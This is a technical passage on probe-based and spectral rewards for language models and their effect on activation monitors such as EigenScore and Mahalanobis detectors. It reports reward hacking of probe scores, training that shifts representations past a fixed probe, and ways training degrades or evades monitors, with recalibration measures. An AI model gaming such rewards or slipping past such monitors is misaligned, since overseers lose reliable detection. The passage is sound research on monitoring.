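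During training, the reward probes run on activations from a frozen copy of the original Gemma 3 12B, as Prasad and colleagues confirm in their summary of the work. At test time, the probes run on the trained model's activations, which avoids keeping both models in memory.

The probes were trained on labels that Gemini 2.5 Pro produced with web search. They use attention to combine the activations of several tokens, so they are not strictly linear. The reward multiplies the probe's score by two scores that the original model assigns by reading the text, one for whether it is legible and one for whether it is on topic.

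After 360 training steps, the complete system produced 58% fewer false claims (hallucinations) than the original model. Only 10 percentage points came from the model making fewer false claims on its own. Another 35 came from inserting corrections and retractions into the response, which made later errors less likely, and 13 came from resolving the flagged claims themselves. The same monitoring and inserted corrections reduced false claims by about 31% in the untrained model, so training accounts for roughly half of the total effect.

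The reward probes still worked on the trained model, as the earlier comparison of best-of-32 choices showed. The monitoring probes also remained usable. In a test without inserted corrections, 88% of the claims they flagged were false, and they flagged 61% of all false claims. Prasad and colleagues give no matching figures for the original model, so we could not detect a modest decline. Training also put less optimization pressure on the monitoring probes, because it never rewarded their scores.

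Prasad and colleagues interpret the results as evidence that changing behavior is much easier than changing representations. However, the scorer was frozen, so changing the representations could not have raised the reward. The experiment therefore does not test whether representations would change under a reward that depended on them. The paper acknowledges that more optimization could change the result.

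### A feature reward for a robot

*When Internal Feedback Goodharts* (2026) avoids drift because it does not train the model. The experiment used Octo-Base, a model that controls simulated robots, and a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents each activation as a combination of a few features. Some features distinguished tasks and phases of a movement, and in a small pilot they were associated with success. The researchers sampled several short sequences of actions and chose the one whose features gave the highest reward.

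The chosen actions had much higher feature rewards than randomly chosen ones, but the robot succeeded in only one of four test episodes. Octo's normal procedure succeeded in all four, and the researchers' sampling procedure without the feature reward succeeded in three.

Four episodes are too few to show that the reward did harm. Choosing sequences at random or by random features also led to one success, so the drop may come from the reranking procedure itself. The experiment shows only that the researchers could optimize the feature reward without improving success. Selection by the Countdown probe did help, perhaps because that probe was trained on labeled outcomes, whereas a sparse autoencoder is trained to reconstruct activations.

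### Differences in design

The Countdown project and RLFR both trained a language model on probe scores, with opposite outcomes. Their designs differ in several ways at once.

| | Countdown, probe as reward | RLFR |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the activations | Copy of the model, reloaded each round from the latest checkpoint | Original model throughout |
| Other parts of the reward | Small KL penalty | Scores for legibility and relevance |
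| Probe | Linear, reads one token | Attention-based, reads many tokens |
| AUC before use as a reward | 0.98 | 0.88 |
| Model size | 0.5 billion parameters | 12 billion parameters |
| Training steps | 100 | 360 |

The probe's accuracy before training does not explain the difference, because the more accurate probe gave the worse result. The number of steps doesn't explain it either, although steps may differ in size between the two projects.

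The source of the activations may have contributed to the collapse. Yeung and Ramaswamy call their scorer frozen, but reloading it made it a live scorer with a delay, so changes in the model's representations could feed back into the reward. However, the stock phrases are a change in the text, and a frozen scorer could have overrated them too. Zhao and colleagues' model exploited a frozen self-certainty score in a broadly similar way.

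The extra scores in RLFR could have blocked some exploits, since multiplying by a low relevance score removes most of the reward for an irrelevant response. They would not stop a fluent and relevant falsehood. The difficulty of the desired behavior probably mattered too. A 12-billion-parameter model can fairly easily learn to write a retraction, which only has to name the doubtful claim and express uncertainty. By contrast, to reach a probe score of 0.99 without exploiting the probe, the Countdown model would have had to solve almost every problem.

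The two projects also measured success differently. In the Countdown project, a program that checked answers exactly revealed the failure. In RLFR, the grader that evaluated the trained model used the same prompts and tools as the grader that labeled the probes' training data, so the model could have exploited the grader's errors without anyone noticing. Prasad and colleagues checked examples by hand to reduce this risk. No experiment has varied these factors one at a time, so it is unknown how much each contributed.

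### Training through the probe

Differentiating the loss through a probe lets training change the activations directly. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) applied such a loss to Mistral 7B and to a version of Llama 3 8B without refusal behavior. The loss pushed the activations of the models' responses toward the harmless side of a probe for harmful content, while a KL penalty limited other changes.

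With a fixed probe, the loss fell to zero, but the responses stayed harmful. The activations of harmful and harmless responses had shifted together across the probe's boundary, like the two classes that move by −2 in the example above. Updating the probe after every training step reduced harmful responses, and the probe's direction turned by up to about 90 degrees. That angle may overstate how far the classes rotated, because two probes can have different weights even when the class means differ along the same direction.

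A new linear probe could still detect harmful content after training.

| Probe used in training | AUROC of a new probe, Mistral 7B | AUROC of a new probe, Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Fixed | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Updated at each step | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Fitted from scratch at each step | 0.88 | 0.90 |

The information was still present but had moved. The figures come from the best layer in each model, so they may not reflect losses in other layers. When training used a probe fitted from scratch at each step, the information in some later layers became harder to read.

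Fel and colleagues found a similar pattern in reinforcement learning. Passing gradients through the score substantially degraded the original probe, and refitting restored it. Without those gradients, the original probe stayed largely reliable in the runs they evaluated. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) report a counterexample in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*. In their case, an ordinary reward penalty from a probe was enough to shift the trained model's representations.

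### From one direction to the whole spectrum

A spectral reward has the same value after any rotation of the representations, so it doesn't favor movement along one known direction as a probe reward does. It therefore neither targets a particular probe nor keeps that probe accurate.

To see what a differentiated spectral loss would do on its own, suppose that training could move every representation freely. Let Z be the matrix of n centered representations, and let f be a smooth measure of the eigenvalues λᵢ of their covariance matrix, with eigenvectors in the columns of U. Following the gradient to increase f gives

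dZ/dt = (2/n) Z U diag(∂f/∂λᵢ) Uᵀ.

This stretches or shrinks the representations along the existing eigenvectors without rotating them. For stable rank, the leading direction shrinks and the others grow, as in the first table's row where the first axis shrinks. A probe refitted without a penalty would keep its accuracy as long as no direction vanished. A fixed probe that combines several directions could get worse, because their relative sizes would change.

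Real networks have less freedom, since the same weights produce all the representations. A change that raises the spectral measure could also rotate the representations or remove a difference between classes. With a frozen scorer, as in SR-GRPO, only drift could affect the probes, and the reward does not determine which directions that drift changes.

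## What happens to monitors built on activations

Variance in directions orthogonal to a linear probe's weights does not affect its output. Other monitors compute their scores from the covariance of the representations, or from a distance scaled by that covariance, so a change in variance in any direction can affect them. A spectral reward can therefore change these monitors' scores even if the representations still contain the same information.

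### EigenScore

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *INSIDE*, introduced EigenScore to detect hallucinations. They assume that a model repeats itself when it knows an answer and gives answers with different meanings when it is guessing. Their method samples K = 10 answers to a question, takes the middle-layer representation of each answer's last token and computes

E = (1/K) Σᵢ log(λᵢ + α).

Here λ₁, …, λ_K are the eigenvalues of the matrix of inner products between the answers' vectors, and α = 0.001 keeps the logarithms finite. The method first subtracts the average of each vector's coordinates from that vector, but it does not subtract the mean of the ten answers' vectors. It treats a high score as a sign of hallucination.

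The table shows the score for ten vectors of length 1, and again after every vector doubles in length.

| Ten answers | EigenScore | After doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Identical | −5.99 | −5.85 |
| Two perpendicular groups of five | −5.20 | −4.93 |
| All perpendicular | 0.00 | 1.39 |

Unlike effective rank and stable rank, EigenScore depends on scale. If training lengthens the vectors, the score rises even though the answers agree as much as before, so a fixed threshold flags more answers.

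Chen and colleagues treat spread as a sign of error, whereas Tang and Yang reward it. The two ideas are compatible because Chen and colleagues' EigenScore measures differences between answers and Tang and Yang's stable rank measures differences between the tokens of one answer, so raising one does not necessarily raise the other.

Reinforcement learning could also make EigenScore too low, because it often makes a model's responses less random, as Zhang and colleagues found early in GRPO training. Suppose a model gives the same wrong answer in five of ten samples before training and in all ten afterwards. Its EigenScore falls even though it is wrong more often. Chen and colleagues recognized that their method doesn't detect consistent errors, and they tried to make such errors rarer by clipping each unit's most extreme activations, with limits based on 3,000 recently stored token vectors.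 Although these limits would adapt to a retrained model, the threshold for flagging an answer would not.

*D-Score* (2026) presents a detector that needs only one response and uses the singular values of the uncentered matrix of token representations. Tang and Yang compute their reward from the same kind of matrix, so training on stable rank acts on the spectrum that the detector uses. With a frozen scorer, training could shift the detector's scores just by changing the texts the model writes, even if the representation of any given text stayed the same.

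### Mahalanobis distance

Another kind of monitor flags inputs that differ from those seen before. It stores the mean μ and covariance C of the representations of normal inputs, then computes the squared Mahalanobis distance of each new representation h:

D² = (h − μ)ᵀ C⁻¹ (h − μ).

The inverse covariance gives a deviation less weight in directions where the variance is usually large. A deviation of 2 adds 4 to D² where the variance is 1, but only 0.04 where it is 100. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) uses this distance in a safety filter for language models. The filter computes an input's distance to the average safe prompt and to the average unsafe prompt, and flags the input as unfamiliar if the smaller distance exceeds a threshold.

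If normal representations follow a Gaussian distribution in 100 dimensions, the squared distance D² has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of about 14. A threshold of 136 gives a false-alarm rate of 1%. If training doubles the variance in 90 directions and the monitor stays the same, the mean for normal inputs rises to 90 × 2 + 10 = 190, and the monitor flags more than 98% of them. If the variance halves instead, the mean falls to 90 × 0.5 + 10 = 55. An anomaly that adds 60 to D² would score about 160 in the original model, but now scores about 115 and usually passes.

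In general, if training changes the mean to μ′ and the covariance to C′, the expected squared distance of a normal input becomes

tr(C⁻¹C′) + (μ′ − μ)ᵀ C⁻¹ (μ′ − μ).

A spectral measure such as stable rank does not determine the expected squared Mahalanobis distance under the original variances. Suppose one direction has variance 100 and 99 others have variance 1, giving a stable rank of 1.99 and an expected squared distance of 100. Halving the large variance raises the stable rank to 2.98 and lowers the expected squared distance to 99.5. Doubling the 99 small variances also raises the stable rank to 2.98, but it raises the expected squared distance to 199. Both changes would earn the same stable-rank reward, although only the second would make the monitor useless.

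Small variances matter because the monitor divides by them, which also lets it detect subtle anomalies. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) measures how a prompt's representation changes from each layer to the next, and reports that the clearest anomalies appear in coordinates that normally vary little. Training that flattens the spectrum by raising small variances would add noise in those coordinates.

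The distance also has limits unrelated to training. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for detecting unfamiliar situations in reinforcement learning, lists its sensitivity to errors in the covariance estimate and its assumption that the data form a roughly elliptical cloud. When the covariance is estimated from 200 Gaussian samples in 100 dimensions, a new input from the same distribution has an expected squared distance of about 204 instead of 100. With fewer samples than dimensions, the estimated matrix has no inverse. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints* avoids these estimation problems within each layer by using only the variance of each coordinate.

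### What recalibration can repair

A developer can run the changed model on new normal inputs and set the threshold at the 99th percentile of their scores. This restores the 1% false-alarm rate without any labeled anomalies. The developer can also re-estimate the mean and covariance.

The table compares these options in the 100-dimensional example. The anomaly shifts the representation by a fixed amount within the 90 changed directions, which adds 60 to the squared distance under the old covariance.

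| | Original model | Variance doubled | Variance halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal inputs flagged, old threshold of 136 | 1% | Over 98% | Almost none |
| Anomalies flagged, old threshold of 136 | 88% | Almost all | 7% |
| New threshold, old covariance | – | 259 | 76 |
| Anomalies flagged, new threshold only | – | 38% | Over 99% |
| Anomalies flagged, new covariance and threshold | – | 36% | Over 99% |

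Recalibration fully repairs the monitor when the variance has halved. When the variance has doubled, recalibration stops the false alarms, but the monitor misses most anomalies. Normal inputs now vary more in the directions that would reveal the anomaly, so the same shift adds only 30 to the monitor's score under the new covariance. An anomaly confined to the ten unchanged directions would be easier to detect. Resetting the threshold alone catches 37% of such anomalies, and re-estimating the covariance as well raises this to 88%.

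How well the monitor works also depends on whether anomalies move farther from the normal mean as the variance grows. If training applies the same invertible linear map to all representations, including those of anomalies, re-estimating the mean and covariance restores the original Mahalanobis distances exactly. But if training gives anomalous inputs the same representations as normal ones, no threshold can separate them.

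If the trained model already behaves badly on some of the supposedly normal inputs in the new calibration data, the monitor will treat that behavior as normal. Checking a low false-alarm rate also takes many inputs. With 1,000 normal inputs and a true rate of 1%, the monitor flags about ten, give or take three, which is a relative error of about 30%. With 10,000 inputs, the relative error falls to about 10%.

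Recalibrating EigenScore takes more compute because the model must generate ten answers to every calibration question. If the questions are unlabeled, the developer can only set the share of answers that the monitor flags. The developer needs labels to find out how many of the flagged answers are wrong.

### Embedding length as a monitor

PolarReg, the variant of LeJEPA that controls the lengths and directions of embeddings separately, could allow a threshold for detecting unfamiliar images to be set without calibration data. Das and Chaudhari expected unfamiliar images to get short embeddings because images whose views disagree get shorter ones. The intended distribution of lengths is known before training. In 256 dimensions, a typical length is 16, and only 1% should fall below about 14.4.

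For an encoder trained on ImageNet, embedding length separated unfamiliar images (galaxies, chest X-rays and retina scans) from ordinary ImageNet photographs with an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.95. For photographs averaged over blocks of 8 × 8 pixels, the AUROC was 0.99. The method missed mild blur and changes in contrast, which the encoder had learned to ignore because its training views included them. Embedding length also indicated how reliable a classification was. A linear probe was right on 76.7% of all validation images, but on 91.8% of the tenth with the longest embeddings.

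In this case, training on a statistic made the monitor possible. However, these AUROC values do not show that the theoretical threshold gives the intended false-alarm rate. LeJEPA's encoders did not match their target distribution, so a developer would still need to check the threshold on ordinary images. Later training without the regularizer could also change the lengths.

If the embeddings have a mean near zero and a covariance near the identity matrix, the squared Mahalanobis distance D² is approximately the squared length of the embedding. A Mahalanobis monitor flags large values of D², so it would pass images whose embeddings are unusually short.

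### Answer length as a confound

A hallucination detector can score well by measuring answer length. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) tested this with Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B on three question-answering datasets. Wrong answers tended to be longer and to vary more in length. The table gives each score's average AUROC and correlation with answer length. Semantic entropy, one of the comparison methods, groups sampled answers by meaning and measures how widely the answers spread across the groups.

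| Score | AUROC, Llama | AUROC, Mistral | Correlation with length, Llama | Correlation with length, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EigenScore | 0.747 | 0.694 | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| Effective rank | 0.678 | 0.697 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.773 | 0.732 | 0.44 | 0.63 |
| Length of one answer | 0.671 | 0.693 | – | – |
| Average length of the samples | 0.721 | 0.713 | – | – |
| Standard deviation of the lengths | 0.751 | 0.610 | – | – |

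The best length measure did slightly better than EigenScore with both models, though the best measure was different for each model. Semantic entropy did better than all three. A language model labeled the answers for this comparison and counted refusals as hallucinations, so part of the length signal could come from refusals.

Earlier evaluations often used ROUGE labels, which mark an answer as wrong if it shares too few words with a reference answer. Answers of more than 100 tokens consistently fell below the usual cutoff, whether or not they were true, so these labels make a detector that tracks length look more accurate. Without example answers in the prompt, EigenScore's average AUROC for Mistral was 0.817 with ROUGE labels and 0.656 with the language model's labels. Chen and colleagues used ROUGE and embedding similarity in their original evaluation, so their results may overstate EigenScore's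 accuracy.

*OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a newer benchmark, also found modest performance for EigenScore. It tested 16 detectors on four models, using labels from a language model. On question answering, EigenScore's AUROC was 0.59 to 0.64, while SAPLMA, a classifier trained on hidden states, reached 0.74 to 0.81. EigenScore did better in some other settings, such as mathematics problems with Qwen3-14B, where it reached 0.82. The benchmark used five samples and averaged the token representations, whereas the original method used ten samples and the last token, which may explain some of the difference from the original results.

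Spectral detectors can look less accurate after controlling for length. Dahlem, Maniloff and Misiura (2026) found in *Self-Attention as Transport* that this control lowered the AUROC of spectral features of attention by up to 0.28. Some signal remained, but its sign differed between two datasets. Hallucinations were associated with attention concentrated in a bottleneck on one dataset and with diffuse attention on the other, so a threshold set on the first would tend to flag the wrong responses on the second.

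Output length does not explain every detector's results. The latent-state detector in *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026) had a higher AUROC than an external judge in every length band, for example 0.966 against 0.894 for the shortest outputs. In *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026), one model's hallucination rate was 27% in the shortest fifth of its responses and 85% in the longest fifth, but the paper's uncertainty scores showed no consistent dependence on length.

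A detector's score can also correlate with length because wrong answers are both longer and less confident. *The First Token Knows* (2026) tests for this by removing the effect of correctness from both the score and the length. With Llama, the correlation weakened from −0.16 to −0.02 on PopQA, a set of factual questions, but only from −0.23 to −0.18 on TriviaQA.

### What hidden states add

A monitor that reads activations is worth using only if it improves on what can already be learned from the text and the token probabilities. In chest X-ray interpretation, for example, *HalluCXR* (2026) found that length alone predicted hallucinations with an AUROC of 0.843. Adding confidence and two properties of the query raised this only to 0.858, so a more complex monitor would have to beat a strong baseline that is very easy to compute.

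Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, directly measured how much hidden states help detect errors. They trained a classifier on the prompt, the answer's text and format, its token probabilities, and the agreement between samples, then added the score of a hidden-state probe. In the recall task, the model had to supply the catalog number of a cybersecurity technique or weakness, and an answer counted as an error if the number did not exist. The other task used multiple-choice questions. The last column shows the gain in AUROC as a fraction of the gap between the first classifier's AUROC and a perfect score of 1.

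| Task and model | Without hidden states | With hidden states | Gain | Share of remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.9889 | 0.9905 | 0.0016 | 14% |
| Recall, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.9712 | 0.9752 | 0.0040 | 14% |
| Multiple choice, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.8221 | 0.8498 | 0.0277 | 16% |
| Multiple choice, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.7689 | 0.8075 | 0.0387 | 17% |

The absolute gains differ greatly, but hidden states close a similar share of the remaining gap each time. The recall baseline may also be unusually strong because the same catalog numbers could appear in the training and test data. For Qwen, the catalog number alone gave an AUROC of 0.983. The multiple-choice gain for Llama was 0.0596 when the baseline used only the chosen option, but it shrank when Li, Ma and Wang gave the baseline the full response. A weak baseline can therefore exaggerate the value of activations.

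In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, Kirin (2026) found an increase of 0.066 over length and token confidence on school mathematics problems. Kirin also identified faults in this test. The text sometimes ended where the correct number first appeared, so its length depended on the label, and many answers were counted as wrong only because they were cut off at the token limit.

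A cleaner test on logic questions used only the first 48 tokens of each response, before the model had stated an answer, which removed differences in length. Hidden states raised the AUROC to 0.758, from a token-confidence baseline of 0.515. On a second set of questions, where the baseline included features such as proof depth, the increase was only 0.053, with a 95% interval from −0.006 to 0.109. The probe ranked the correct answer above a wrong answer to the same question in 74% of 73 pairs, so it was not just detecting hard questions. But a simple classifier that counted words and word fragments in the same 48 tokens reached 75%, so the activations offered no clear advantage over the text in this comparison.

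How useful activations are also varies between models. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) read the hidden state before the first answer token. On Kazei's own benchmark, a correctness probe for Qwen3-1.7B was at most about three percentage points more accurate than the best classifier based on the question alone. For Llama 3.2 3B, the advantage was 21 to 25 points on two public datasets. When Kazei moved the Llama probe between datasets without refitting it, it kept about 81% of its advantage over always guessing the more common label.

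Benchmarks can also create a signal that would not exist in use. *PARALLAX* (2026) reports that prewritten answers inflated AUROC by up to 0.43 on four of six common datasets, compared with answers the models generated themselves. Most detectors scored close to chance once this was controlled for. Two supervised probes still reached 0.91 on one dataset, but every method scored between 0.43 and 0.57 on a harder one.

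### When the reward and the monitor agree

These confounds matter when a developer uses an activation monitor to check the results of a spectral reward. In Tang and Yang's data, stable rank correlated with the number of tokens at −0.29. EigenScore's correlation with length was 0.83 for Llama. If length were the only link between the two scores, and these correlations held in the same data, the scores would correlate at about −0.29 × 0.83 = −0.24. Responses with higher stable rank would tend to have lower EigenScores because they were shorter.

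Training on stable rank could then shorten the answers, and the monitor would report fewer hallucinations. The developer might take this as independent confirmation that the answers had become more truthful, although neither score measures truth. Shorter answers may contain fewer false claims because they contain fewer claims. The developer can compare answers of similar length and check their claims against an outside source. If the improvement in the monitor's scores disappears among answers of similar length, its agreement with the reward is weak evidence that the answers became more truthful.

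### Practical measures

Several precautions can reduce these problems, but the evidence for them comes from related experiments. No published experiment compares them on a model trained with a spectral reward.

| Measure | Cost | Evidence | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute the reward with a frozen scorer | One extra pass per response. No second copy of the weights if training changes only adapters | Prasad and colleagues' reward probes still worked after training | The model can exploit the scorer through its text, as in Zhao and colleagues' experiment, and its activations can still drift |
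| Keep monitors out of the reward | Almost no computation, but the monitor cannot guide training | Prasad and colleagues' monitoring probes remained usable | Reward and monitor may share a confound such as length |
| Refit on fresh labels | New responses and reliable labels for each major model version | Refitted probes beat fixed ones by 0.006 to 0.033 AUC in Tsatsos's tests | Refitting cannot recover information that the model no longer represents |
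| Track spectra on fixed text | One pass over the same texts at each checkpoint, with no labels | Li, Agrawal and colleagues detected large changes this way | A spectrum does not reveal rotations or a shifted mean |

Keeping a monitor out of the reward also means not using it to choose between checkpoints, because picking the checkpoint with the fewest alarms also selects for low monitor scores. Using a separate monitor for the final check avoids this, provided it does not rely on the same spectrum or on length.

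New labels are the most expensive part of refitting a monitor, but some changes to a model do not require them. Kirin applied probes that ranked candidate answers in a model trained by reinforcement learning, unchanged, to two earlier versions of that model. Their accuracy was within 0.028 of that of probes fitted to those versions. Developers can use a small labeled sample to check whether an unchanged monitor still works before they commit to a full refit.

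Tracking the spectrum of activations on a fixed set of texts takes little compute, but it can miss changes that affect a monitor. If the variances along two axes are 4 and 1 and training swaps them, every spectral measure stays the same, but the expected squared Mahalanobis distance under the old covariance rises from 2 to 1/4 + 4 = 4.25. Recording the old monitor's scores on the same texts would reveal this change with almost no extra compute. The texts should include known anomalies as well as normal inputs, because a monitor's scores on normal inputs can stay stable even if it no longer detects anomalies.
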